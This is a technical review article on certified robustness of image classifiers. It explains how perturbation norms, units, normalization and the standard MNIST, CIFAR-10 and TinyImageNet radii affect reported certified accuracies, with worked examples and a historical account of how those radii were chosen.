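# Perturbation Radii and Input Normalization in Certified Robustness Results

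## What a certified accuracy at a given radius says

A certified robustness result is a mathematical guarantee that, for some share of the test images, no change up to a stated size can alter a classifier's answer. In most of the literature, the classifier is a neural network that sorts images into classes. Such guarantees are needed because researchers found in the early 2010s that networks that do well on ordinary photographs can fail on copies that look identical to a person. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known case, in which shifting each value in a photograph of a panda by about one grey-level step changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave it. A change chosen to cause an error is called an adversarial perturbation, and the changed image is called an adversarial example.

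One can test a network by searching for such perturbations, but a failed search does not prove that none exist. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, attacked a small digit classifier with projected gradient descent, a search that repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the network's error. After 200 steps from each of 10 random starts, the worst image it found was an "eight" that the network still read as an eight. An exhaustive search over the same range of changes found one that the network read as a two. Certification replaces the search with a proof that covers the whole range.

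### Measuring a change to an image

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A 28 × 28 greyscale image from MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 numbers, and a 32 × 32 colour image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072. The size of a change to that list depends on the norm, the rule used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

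The perturbation radius, written ε, is the largest change that a robustness claim covers, and all the inputs within ε of an image make up the ball around it. In the ℓ∞ norm this ball is a box, because every value may change by up to ε at the same time. In the ℓ2 norm it is round, and the squared changes may add up to at most ε². In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 grey levels, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8.

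The radius of 1.0 and the change of 255 in that example describe the same change at different points between the image file and the network. The file holds whole numbers from 0 to 255. Software then divides them by 255, as the *ToTensor* function does in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The resulting values run from 0.0 to 1.0 and are in pixel space, where one grey-level step is 1/255, or about 0.0039. Many pipelines then normalize the values with PyTorch's *Normalize*, which subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation. The first layer of the network receives these values, which are in normalized space.

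A perturbation can enter at any of these points, and the same change to the picture has a different size at each. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, report all distances on the range 0 to 1, so turning a pixel from full-on to full-off counts as 1.0, not 255. The panda example used different units. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that its ε of 0.007 is the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. Reading 0.007 as a pixel-space radius would make the perturbation seem nearly twice as large as it was. The supplement to *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* recommends one way to avoid this confusion, which is to make normalization the first layer of the network. Any change to the image before that layer is then in the original image coordinates.

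### What counts as certified

Certified accuracy at a radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that the label stays the same throughout the ball of radius ε around the input. Verified error is 100% minus certified accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, so the definition must also require the prediction to be correct. A network that confidently misclassifies an image may provably misclassify everything near it too. At radius zero every prediction is trivially stable, so certified accuracy equals accuracy on unchanged images, usually called clean or natural accuracy.

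The proof comes from a verifier, a program that tries to show that no perturbation within the radius changes the label. Given enough time, a complete verifier will either prove this or find a counterexample. An incomplete verifier is faster but may return no answer. Complete verification of ordinary networks is NP-complete, and the time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so researchers set time limits and count images left undecided as failures. For example, Gowal and colleagues allowed an exact solver ten minutes per image before switching to a faster method.

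Certified accuracy is a lower limit on the share of images for which the network is both correct and robust, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit. The gap between them varies widely. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) compares methods of certified training, which makes a network's robustness easier to prove. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, a network trained with one of these methods (MTL-IBP) classified 78.82% of clean images correctly. It withstood attack on 67.69% of images and was provably robust on 64.41%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. A network trained only against attacks withstood them on 72.41% of images, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each, and the benchmark lists its certified accuracy as roughly zero. The second network may well be more robust than the first, but nobody has proved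 it.

The result also depends on the verifier, even when the network and radius are fixed. For one of their CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, Gowal and colleagues found a verified error of 55.88% with a quick incomplete method and 49.98% with the exact solver.

### A classifier with two pixels

For a linear classifier no verifier is necessary, because the largest safe radius has an exact formula. Take an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, in pixel space, and a classifier that computes

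s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.8

and answers A if s is positive and B if it is negative. The image (0.5, 0.5) has a score of 0.7, so the answer is A.

Suppose each pixel may change by up to ε. Lowering both pixels by ε does the most damage, cutting the score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. The 7 is the ℓ1 norm of the weights, the sum of their absolute values. The prediction stays the same as long as 7ε is less than 0.7, so the ℓ∞ radius is 0.7 / 7 = 0.1. At that distance, the worst-case image is (0.4, 0.4) and its score is zero. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain why tiny perturbations do so much damage. With n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, the score can change by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels for a fixed ε.

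Now suppose ε limits the straight-line distance instead. The score falls fastest when the input moves directly against the weights, in proportion 3 to 4, so a move of length ε can lower it by at most ε√(3² + 4²) = 5ε. The ℓ2 radius is 0.7 / 5 = 0.14, and the nearest point on the boundary is (0.416, 0.388).

Both answers are exact and concern the same classifier and image. The claim that this prediction is robust at radius 0.12 is true in the ℓ2 norm but false in the ℓ∞ norm.

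The radius also depends on which pixel values are permitted. For the image (1, 0), with one white pixel and one black, the score is 0.2 and the formula gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2 / 7, or about 0.029. But the formula assumes that both pixels can be darkened, and one is already black. If the perturbed image is clipped to valid pixel values, only darkening the white pixel can lower the score, so the radius increases to 0.2 / 3, or about 0.067.

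### Three ways to use the radius

Deep networks have no such formula, and the three main kinds of certificate bring in the radius at different points.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts by replacing each input value x with the interval from x − ε to x + ε, where ε is the radius. These intervals form a box of half-width ε. The method then works out, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each value. Where a layer multiplies by a weight matrix W, the centre of the box is multiplied by W as any image would be, and the half-widths r become |W|r, where |W| is the matrix of absolute weights. Where a layer applies an increasing function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the method applies it to both ends of the interval. It certifies the image if the lower limit of the correct class's score is above the upper limit of every other class's score. Mao and colleagues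 give a toy case, y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies in [−2, 2], the ReLU output in [0, 2] and y in [0, 2], which proves that y is never negative. With inputs between −2 and 2, the interval for y would be [−2, 2], which doesn't prove this. The intervals contain every possible value but are often too wide, because the method ignores how values depend on one another. Related bound-propagation methods use linear limits instead and get tighter results with more computation. On the two-pixel classifier, the IBP bound is exact, since the half-width of the score is 7ε and the radius is again 0.1.

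For a Lipschitz network, the radius is the result of the calculation. The network is designed so that its output changes by at most L times the change in its input, where L is the Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues give the certified radius in the ℓ2 norm as the margin, the gap between the highest score and the runner-up, divided by √2·L. The √2 is needed because one perturbation can lower the top score and raise its rival. With L = 1, a margin of 0.2 certifies a radius of about 0.141, or 36/255. A two-class network with a single score needs no √2, and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) gives its radius as the size of the score divided by the constant. The two-pixel classifier has a constant of 5, so its radius is again 0.14. Multiplying the constants of a deep network's layers gives an upper bound on L, but in ordinary networks this bound is usually far too large to be useful,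 so researchers build networks from layers whose constant is 1. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes a finer check that uses a separate constant for the margin over each competing class.

Randomized smoothing changes the classifier itself. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the network on each and takes a majority vote. If the top class wins with probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

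R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius is about 0.58. For a fixed vote the radius is proportional to σ, so it inherits whatever units the noise has. More noise also makes the image harder to recognise, which lowers p_A, so raising σ is not free.

Since a program can only estimate the probabilities from samples, the guarantee holds with high probability. Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. With those settings, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most about 3.8σ. The MNIST results in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* show this limit. With σ = 0.25, the limit is about 0.95, and a plainly trained smoothed network has a certified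 accuracy of 93.3% at radius 0.75 and zero at radius 1.00.

### Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows

A smaller ball lies entirely inside a larger one with the same centre and norm. Any proof that covers the larger ball covers the smaller one too, so an image that counts as certified at 0.3 also counts at 0.1. Raising the radius can remove images from the certified set and can never add any. (A verifier might run out of time at the smaller radius after succeeding at the larger one, but the proof it already has still applies.)

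Certified accuracy can fall steeply as the radius grows. The largest CIFAR-10 network that Hu and colleagues trained without extra data has a clean accuracy of 85.0% and a certified accuracy of 73.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, 58.8% at 72/255 and 43.3% at 108/255.

A mistake about the radius therefore affects the reported accuracy in a predictable way. If the true radius is smaller than the stated one, the reported accuracy is at least as high as the correct figure, and usually higher, while a larger true radius makes the method look worse than it is. Even a small mistake can matter. At 36/255, the network of Hu and colleagues leads an earlier one, BRONet, by 2.6 points. BRONet has a clean accuracy of 81.6% and a certified accuracy of 70.6%, and linear interpolation between the two suggests it would match the newer network's 73.2% at a radius of about 27/255. By that estimate, the lead would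 disappear if the newer network's result had been measured at 27/255 and mislabelled as 36/255.

All this applies to one network at a time. Gowal and colleagues report verified errors on MNIST of 2.23%, 4.48%, 8.05% and 14.88% at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, but they did not train all the networks with the same radius, so these results do not show how one network's certified accuracy falls as the radius grows.

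To compare two certified accuracies on the same dataset, a reader needs to know:

- The norm. The two-pixel classifier is robust to 0.1 in one and 0.14 in the other.
- The evaluation radius, at which the authors computed the certified accuracy.
- The units of that radius: grey levels, pixel space or normalized space.
- The allowed pixel range. A proof over the clipped ball covers fewer inputs than a proof over the full ball, and so it is easier to obtain.
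- The training radius, which is the radius in the training loss. It does not alter what a certificate proves, but it does affect how many images get one. The 2.23% above, at an evaluation radius of 0.1, came from a network with a training radius of 0.2, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, treat the ratio between the two radii as one more setting to tune. Methods that also search for adversarial examples during training have an attack radius, which may differ from both.

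## Where the standard ℓ∞ radii come from and what they mean

Papers on certified training mostly report results at the same five ℓ∞ radii, measured in pixel space: 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 1/255 on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. The usual ℓ2 radius, 36/255, has a separate history. The researchers who established the first four ℓ∞ radii gave few reasons for them, but the order in which the values appeared helps explain them. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the larger radius came from work on attacks and the smaller one from work on proofs.

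### MNIST 0.3 and CIFAR-10 8/255

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) popularised adversarial training, in which a network learns from images perturbed during training by projected gradient descent. The paper used a radius of 0.3 for MNIST, with pixels scaled to [0, 1], and 8 grey levels for CIFAR-10, which is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the same scale. Under the strongest attacks tested, the MNIST network kept an accuracy of 89.3% and the CIFAR-10 network 45.8%, but neither figure is a certified accuracy.

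Mądry and colleagues gave no reason for either value. They wanted the permitted perturbations to capture how similar two images look, considered the ℓ∞ ball a natural way to do this, and left better measures of similarity to future research. They did note that no classifier can do better than guess if an attacker can change every pixel by more than 0.5, because the attacker can then turn any image into the same uniform grey. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had earlier reported an accuracy of 70% at a radius of 0.7, which Mądry and colleagues took as a sign that the attack in that test was too weak.

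Later in 2017, *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples* suggested why 0.3 might have been a convenient place to stop. It reported adversarial training of the same MNIST network at radii from 0.1 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1. Training failed at every radius above 0.3, where the distortion is also easy to see. It is unknown whether Mądry and colleagues had this limit in mind. The limit came from the training method rather than the dataset, since Gowal and colleagues later certified most test digits at 0.4.

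### MNIST 0.1

Researchers who wanted proofs began with a radius of 0.1, a third of that size. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) trained a network with a single hidden layer of 500 units and bounded its worst-case error with a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that standard software can solve exactly. The network misclassified 4.2% of clean digits, and the certificate guaranteed that no perturbation within 0.1 could raise the error above 35%.

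Shortly afterwards, *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) reported a deeper convolutional network with a verified error of 5.82% at the same radius and a clean error of 1.80%. A network of the same design trained without the defense had a clean error of 1.07%, but an attack within radius 0.1 raised its error to 81.68%. A radius of 0.1 was therefore a demanding test for an undefended network, even though it was much smaller than the radius used in adversarial training.

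Neither team explained the value 0.1 when introducing it. Raghunathan and colleagues did defend the general approach, arguing that an imperceptible change is hard to define formally, that a bound on the ℓ∞ norm is a common proxy, and that nobody yet knew how to build accurate and robust classifiers even for the proxy. They also compared their method with that of Wong and Kolter, who supplied a network with the same single hidden layer, trained in their own way. The certified bound on the error was 26% for that network and 35% for Raghunathan and colleagues' network. Each method gave a nearly useless bound, 93% or 99%, on the network trained with the other. Later work then had a published bound at radius 0.1 to improve on.

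There was also a technical reason to prefer small radii. If the input to a ReLU keeps the same sign throughout the ball, the ReLU is linear there and Wong and Kolter's method represents it exactly. If the input can take either sign, the method replaces the ReLU with a triangle that contains its graph, which loosens the bound. A larger ε lets more ReLU inputs take either sign. On small random networks, Wong and Kolter found that the bound was very tight at small radii and got much looser as ε rose to 0.25. Even at 0.1, some training runs got stuck unless they started at 0.05 and raised the radius gradually.

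Wong and Kolter varied the radius by dataset. They used 0.1 again for Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing images in the same format as MNIST, but 0.05 for sensor data on human activity and 0.01 for photographs of house numbers. None of these three settings became one of the five standard ones.

### CIFAR-10 2/255 and TinyImageNet 1/255

The smaller CIFAR-10 radius appeared in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018). The paper made the earlier method efficient enough for larger networks by estimating parts of the bound from random projections, so that computation grew in proportion to the number of hidden units instead of its square. It reported results at two radii on each dataset. The table shows its lowest verified errors for a single network.

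| Dataset | Radius ε | In grey levels | Clean error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 25.5 | 1.08% | 3.67% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 76.5 | 14.87% | 43.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 2 | 31.72% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8 | 71.33% | 78.22% |

These numbers are now only of historical interest, but they show how poorly certified training worked at the larger radii. Wong and colleagues described 8/255 as the radius typically considered in empirical work, which tests defences by attacking them. At that radius, their best single network classified fewer than 30% of clean images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Adversarial training did much better against attacks at 8/255, with an error of about 53%. For 2/255, Wong and colleagues cited an earlier verified error of 80% from Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), which their own network reduced to 46.11%.

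The second radius was probably adopted because certified methods could show progress on it. Results at 8/255 could be compared with the attack literature, but it is hard to tell good ideas from bad ones when methods misclassify most clean images.

Wong and colleagues also identified a reason for the poor results at large radii. In a network with one hidden layer, minimizing their bound adds a penalty to the training loss equal to ε times the sum of the absolute values in a product of the weight matrices, so a larger ε pushes more of the weights to zero. They found that many filters in the trained networks had become identically zero. Consistent with this explanation, their large convolutional network had a lower verified error than their small one at the two small radii (3.67% against 4.99% on MNIST, 46.59% against 52.75% on CIFAR-10), but a higher error at the two large radii (45.66% against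 43.10% on MNIST, 83.43% against 79.25% on CIFAR-10).

To recover some of the unused capacity, the 2018 paper also used cascades, in which networks are trained in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. The cascades lowered the verified error to 36.41% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and to 3.13% on MNIST at 0.1, but raised the clean error. Anyone who cites the 2018 results should state whether they come from a single network or a cascade, because the abstract gives the cascade figures.

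Results on TinyImageNet came later. The earliest that Mao and colleagues list at 1/255 is from Xu and colleagues (2020), with a clean accuracy of 25.62% and a certified accuracy of 17.93%. Xu and colleagues bounded the training loss directly instead of bounding the score of every class, which reduced the computation by a factor equal to the number of classes. This made the experiment feasible with TinyImageNet's 200 classes.

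### The radii as changes to a picture

On the 0–255 pixel scale, a radius of 0.3 on MNIST lets a black pixel rise to level 76 and a white pixel fall to level 179. A radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 lets each value move by at most 8 levels, so the larger MNIST radius is almost ten times the larger CIFAR-10 radius.

An 8-bit image file stores only whole levels, so a radius of 0.1, which equals 25.5 levels, allows a change of at most 25 levels in a saved image. On TinyImageNet, 1/255 is the smallest radius at which the ball contains any other image that such a file could store. The certificates are slightly more general because they also cover all the fractional values between levels.

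### Distances between classes

A classifier can be robust at radius ε on two images with different labels only if the images differ by more than 2ε in at least one pixel value. Otherwise, their average would lie within ε of both, and the classifier would have to give it both labels. The difference must therefore be more than 0.6 on MNIST at radius 0.3, and more than 16 grey levels on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255.

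Wong and Kolter applied this rule in a small demonstration. They scattered 12 points in a unit square, at least 0.16 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, and gave each a random label. With a radius of 0.08, the boxes around the points could touch but not overlap. Ordinary training produced a classifier whose boundaries cut through some of the boxes, while their method produced one that provably labelled every box correctly.

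MNIST digits with different labels are far apart by this standard. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a single pixel with ink in one digit and none in the other puts the two almost 1.0 apart. Existing certificates also show this separation. The best networks in the benchmark of Mao and colleagues have a certified accuracy of about 94% at 0.3, so any two digits among that 94% with different labels must differ by more than 0.6 in at least one pixel. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the same argument covers only about 35% of the test images.

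The near-binary pixels also let a network ignore such large changes. Its first step could set every value below 0.5 to 0 and every other value to 1. If a digit is perfectly black and white, a perturbation of 0.3 leaves black pixels at 0.3 or less and white pixels at 0.7 or more, so this step restores the original digit exactly. The same is true for any radius below 0.5. Wong and Kolter therefore regarded this step as a reasonable defence on MNIST. It would ruin a photograph, because intermediate values carry most of the content.

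Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training produces a version of this trick on its own. In their robust MNIST network, only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer were active, and each had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes ReLU(αx − β) for a pixel value x, which is zero until the pixel is bright enough. It removes any perturbation that leaves a dark pixel below the threshold, but changes to bright pixels still get through. When the researchers built these features into networks by hand, a simple attack fooled the networks on every test image. Thresholding is therefore part of the explanation for the high scores at 0.3, but the later layers matter too.

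### Perturbations that change the digit

The distance between two digits in the dataset is not enough to judge a radius, because the ball around a digit also contains images outside the dataset, and some of them may look like a different digit. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such images. They searched for changes within the radius that alter a person's answer but not the network's, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

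The researchers' program started with 100 random MNIST test digits. For each one, it tried small rotations and shifts of training images of other digits and picked the closest match. It then altered the original using that match as a guide, with a full radius of 0.3 or 0.4. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a label other than the original.

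All the raters agreed on 98 of the 100 untouched digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. At a radius of 0.3, the program changed the label of 21% of the digits and the hand-made alterations changed 26%. At 0.4, the program changed 37% and the hand-made alterations changed 88%. The program's results are therefore a lower limit on how many labels can be changed, since the hand-made alterations changed many more at 0.4.

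Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network by Zhang and colleagues (2019) with a certified accuracy of 87% at 0.4. The network gave the original label for 96% of the program's 100 altered digits, as its certificate would suggest. But it matched the raters' labels on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the hand-made digits, so the proof, though mathematically correct, guarantees the wrong answer for many of these images.

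This test was at 0.4, which is not one of the standard radii, but the rater study also has implications for 0.3. A classifier that always agreed with the raters would have to change its answer somewhere within a radius of 0.3 on 21 of the 100 digits, so its certified accuracy could be at most about 79%. Even allowing for a sampling error of roughly eight points in either direction, that limit is well below the 94% that trained networks now reach. Some of the certificates at 0.3 must therefore cover images that most people would label differently.

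Tramèr and colleagues argue that a network can be wrong in this way and still do well on the test set because datasets contain features that predict the label and are very hard to disturb, but have little to do with what people look at. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 gives some information about whether an MNIST digit is an 8, even after perturbations of 0.4.

They made this point precise with an artificial task. One feature, x₁, is either +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. Another, x₂, is +1 or −1 and matches the true label for almost every example in the dataset. A shift of slightly more than 0.5 in x₁ changes the true label. But a classifier that uses only x₂ gives the same prediction under any perturbation up to 0.99, so its robust accuracy is nearly perfect at a radius where the true label can change.

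No single radius is exactly right, though 0.1 is probably much safer than 0.3. If the radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest image of another class, the network may still fail on larger changes that a person would consider harmless, and if it is larger, the network has to misclassify that nearest image. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance measure without this defect would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because such a measure could be used to label new images by their nearest neighbour. They also found that adversarial training even at radii below 0.1 made networks somewhat more likely to miss real changes of digit.

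### Whether the CIFAR-10 radii are too large

The standard CIFAR-10 radii look much safer. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) describe perturbations of 8/255 as imperceptible. They say some images look partly different at 16/255, and at 32/255 a person would label many of them differently. They show a frog that looks a little like a deer after a change of 16/255. Ordinary adversarial training would still train the network to call it a frog, and they blame such conflicts for a large loss of clean accuracy. In one comparison, raising the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 cut clean accuracy from 81.12% to 64.93%.

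These judgements come from looking at example images, whereas the MNIST result came from a panel of raters. Work by Sharif and colleagues (2018), which Tramèr and colleagues cite, also supports them. In it, changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and that is about three times the larger standard radius and more than twelve times the smaller one. So of the four older settings, only MNIST at 0.3 has direct evidence of label changes inside the ball.

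### Comparison or realism

One could reply that a standard radius exists so that researchers can compare methods, and need not describe a real attacker or the limits of human vision. The people who introduced the radii wrote in a similar spirit. Wong and Kolter noted that patterned glasses had fooled face recognition and simple rotations had fooled image classifiers, although neither is a small change in the ℓ∞ norm. Wong and colleagues listed deciding which perturbations a network *should* withstand among the field's major challenges.

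This is a good defence of a fixed radius as long as a higher score means a better network. That seems a fair assumption at 2/255 and 8/255, since people would give nearly all the perturbed images their original label and the methods still fail on many of them. It is doubtful at MNIST 0.3, where a method can gain by ignoring changes that would lead people to relabel the image. The six certified training methods that Mao and colleagues tested there all score between 93.64% and 93.95%, and a lead of a tenth of a percentage point in that range is poor evidence that one method is better than another.

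The settings have nevertheless changed very little. Mao and colleagues used these five in their 2025 benchmark and compared their results with those published from 2020 to 2024. In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with the results of that benchmark and of the original papers. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, considered only ℓ∞ perturbations because that is standard in certified training.

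The computation needed to test other radii helps keep the standard ones in use. Mao and colleagues observe that researchers often copy earlier results from the literature because retraining and re-verifying the networks takes so much computation. Someone who chose 3/255 for good reasons would have no published numbers to compare with and would have to rerun every competing method.

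## The ℓ2 radius 36/255 and comparison across norms

The usual ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10, 36/255 in pixel space, also comes from the 2018 paper by Wong and colleagues. In an appendix, they repeated their experiments in the ℓ2 norm and chose each ℓ2 radius so that its ball had about the same volume as the corresponding ℓ∞ ball. This gave 1.58 for MNIST and 36/255 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 calculation probably counted only one of the three colour channels. Even if the volumes were matched correctly, that would be little evidence of which radius is harder to certify.

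### Deriving 36/255

For an image with d values, the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε∞ is a box with sides of length 2ε∞, so its volume is (2ε∞)^d. The ℓ2 ball of radius ε₂ has volume π^(d/2) · ε₂^d / Γ(d/2 + 1), where Γ is the function that extends factorials to fractions. Wong and colleagues did not set these two expressions equal. They used a simpler conversion, which they described as an overapproximation within a constant factor:

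ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞.

An MNIST image has 784 values, so √(784/π) is 15.8, and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 becomes an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, as published.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 values. With d = 3,072, the square root is 31.3 and the formula converts an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 to an ℓ2 radius of 62.5/255, far from the published 36/255. With d = 1,024, the number of values in a single channel, it gives 36.1/255. The paper doesn't state which d it uses for CIFAR-10, so this explanation is an inference from the arithmetic. The inference is fairly safe because the same formula reproduces the radius for MNIST, whose images have only one channel.

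The table compares the formula with an exact match of the two volumes.

| Image | d | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius from the formula | ℓ2 radius for exactly equal volume | Published ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.1 | 1.58 | 1.36 | 1.58 |
| CIFAR-10, one channel | 1,024 | 2/255 | 36.1/255 | 31.1/255 | 36/255 |
| CIFAR-10, three channels | 3,072 | 2/255 | 62.5/255 | 53.7/255 | 36/255 |

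For large d, the formula overestimates the radius by a factor of √(e/2), or about 1.17. Because volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, the ℓ2 ball of radius 1.58 on MNIST has more than 10^50 times the volume of the ℓ∞ ball it is supposed to match. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 has a smaller volume than the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, by a factor of about 10^534.

Certificates at ℓ2 radius 36/255 are still valid regardless of where the number came from, and two networks tested at that radius can still be compared fairly. The mistake matters only to someone who reads 36/255 as the ℓ2 counterpart of the ℓ∞ radius 2/255.

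To check the MNIST radius of 1.58, Wong and colleagues also report that any two digits in the dataset are at least 3.24 apart in the ℓ2 norm. The radius is slightly less than half that distance, so no two balls of that radius around the digits overlap. They give no such check for CIFAR-10.

### Why equal volume does not mean equal difficulty

A certificate has to hold at the worst point of the ball, and the ball's volume does not determine where that point is. For example, the two-pixel classifier from earlier, s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.8, has an exact safe radius of 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.14 in the ℓ2 norm around the image (0.5, 0.5). A square that extends 0.1 in each direction has an area of 0.04, and so does a circle of radius 0.113. One corner of the square touches the decision boundary, while the circle stops short of it, so the ℓ2 claim is easier to satisfy even though the areas are equal.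 If the classifier used only the first pixel, the ℓ∞ claim would be easier to satisfy, because the circle would extend 0.113 towards the boundary and the square only 0.1.

The same reasoning works for a linear classifier with any number of inputs. Suppose it gives equal weight to k input values and ignores the rest. An ℓ∞ perturbation of radius ε∞ can move each of the k values by ε∞, while an ℓ2 perturbation of radius ε₂ can move them all by only ε₂/√k each. The two can change the output equally when ε₂ = √k · ε∞. For the CIFAR-10 radii of 36/255 and 2/255, they are equal at k = 324, about a tenth of the 3,072 values. The ℓ∞ radius is the stricter test for a classifier that uses more values than that, and the ℓ2 radius is stricter for one that uses fewer. For the MNIST radii, the two are equally strict at about 250 of the 784 pixels.

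In high dimensions, an ℓ∞ ball and an ℓ2 ball of equal volume barely overlap, so certificates for the two balls cover almost entirely different sets of images. On CIFAR-10, a random perturbation from the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 almost always has an ℓ2 length close to 64/255, which puts it outside the ℓ2 ball of the same volume, whose radius is 53.7/255. A random perturbation from that ℓ2 ball typically changes about 120 of the image's values by more than two grey levels, which puts it outside the ℓ∞ ball.

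Wong and colleagues' results fit this picture. The table gives their best single networks by verified error.

| Dataset | Norm | Radius | Clean error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 1.08% | 3.67% |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 1.58 | 11.88% | 55.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 31.72% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 36/255 | 38.80% | 48.04% |

On MNIST, the verified error is fifteen times as high in the ℓ2 norm as in the ℓ∞ norm. One likely reason is that an ℓ2 perturbation of 1.58 can turn two pixels from black to white and still change a third by 0.7, whereas the ℓ∞ perturbation can't change any pixel by more than a tenth of the range. Part of the gap may also come from a looser bound in the ℓ2 norm rather than from a harder task.

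If the ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10 had been computed from all three channels, it would have been 62.5/255, and the verified error would surely have been higher. The closeness of the CIFAR-10 errors therefore may not mean that the volume rule works there.

### Exact conversion between the norms

There is a conversion that needs no assumption about volume or about the classifier. For any perturbation δ of an image with d values,

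‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The first inequality holds because the largest single change is one of the terms in the ℓ2 sum. The second holds because the squares of d changes of size at most ε add up to at most dε². An ℓ2 certificate of radius r therefore covers the ℓ∞ ball of radius r/√d, and an ℓ∞ certificate of radius r covers the ℓ2 ball of radius r. Neither covered radius can be increased without further information, because the corners of the ℓ∞ ball reach the first limit exactly and changes to a single value reach the second.

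On CIFAR-10, √d is 55.4, so:

- An ℓ2 certificate at 36/255 covers an ℓ∞ ball of only 0.65/255.
- To cover the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 111/255, or 0.435.
- To cover 8/255, it needs 443/255, or 1.74.
- An ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255 covers an ℓ2 ball of only 2/255, an eighteenth of the standard ℓ2 radius.

Converting the ℓ2 certificate at 36/255 to ℓ∞ loses almost everything it proves. The resulting ℓ∞ radius of 0.65/255 is less than one grey level, so the ℓ∞ ball contains no 8-bit image except the original. The ℓ2 ball contains a great many others, including images that differ from the original by 36 levels in one value, 4 levels in 81 values, 2 levels in 324 or one level in 1,296.

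For randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise, the ℓ∞ radius R/√d cannot be improved if the certificate uses only the class probabilities at the original image. Cohen and colleagues proved that for every perturbation longer than their ℓ2 radius R, some base network gives the same class probabilities at the original image but a different winning class at the perturbed one. An ℓ∞ ball with a radius larger than R/√d has corners farther than R from its center, so the probabilities cannot certify it. A larger ℓ∞ radius would need different noise or more information about the network.

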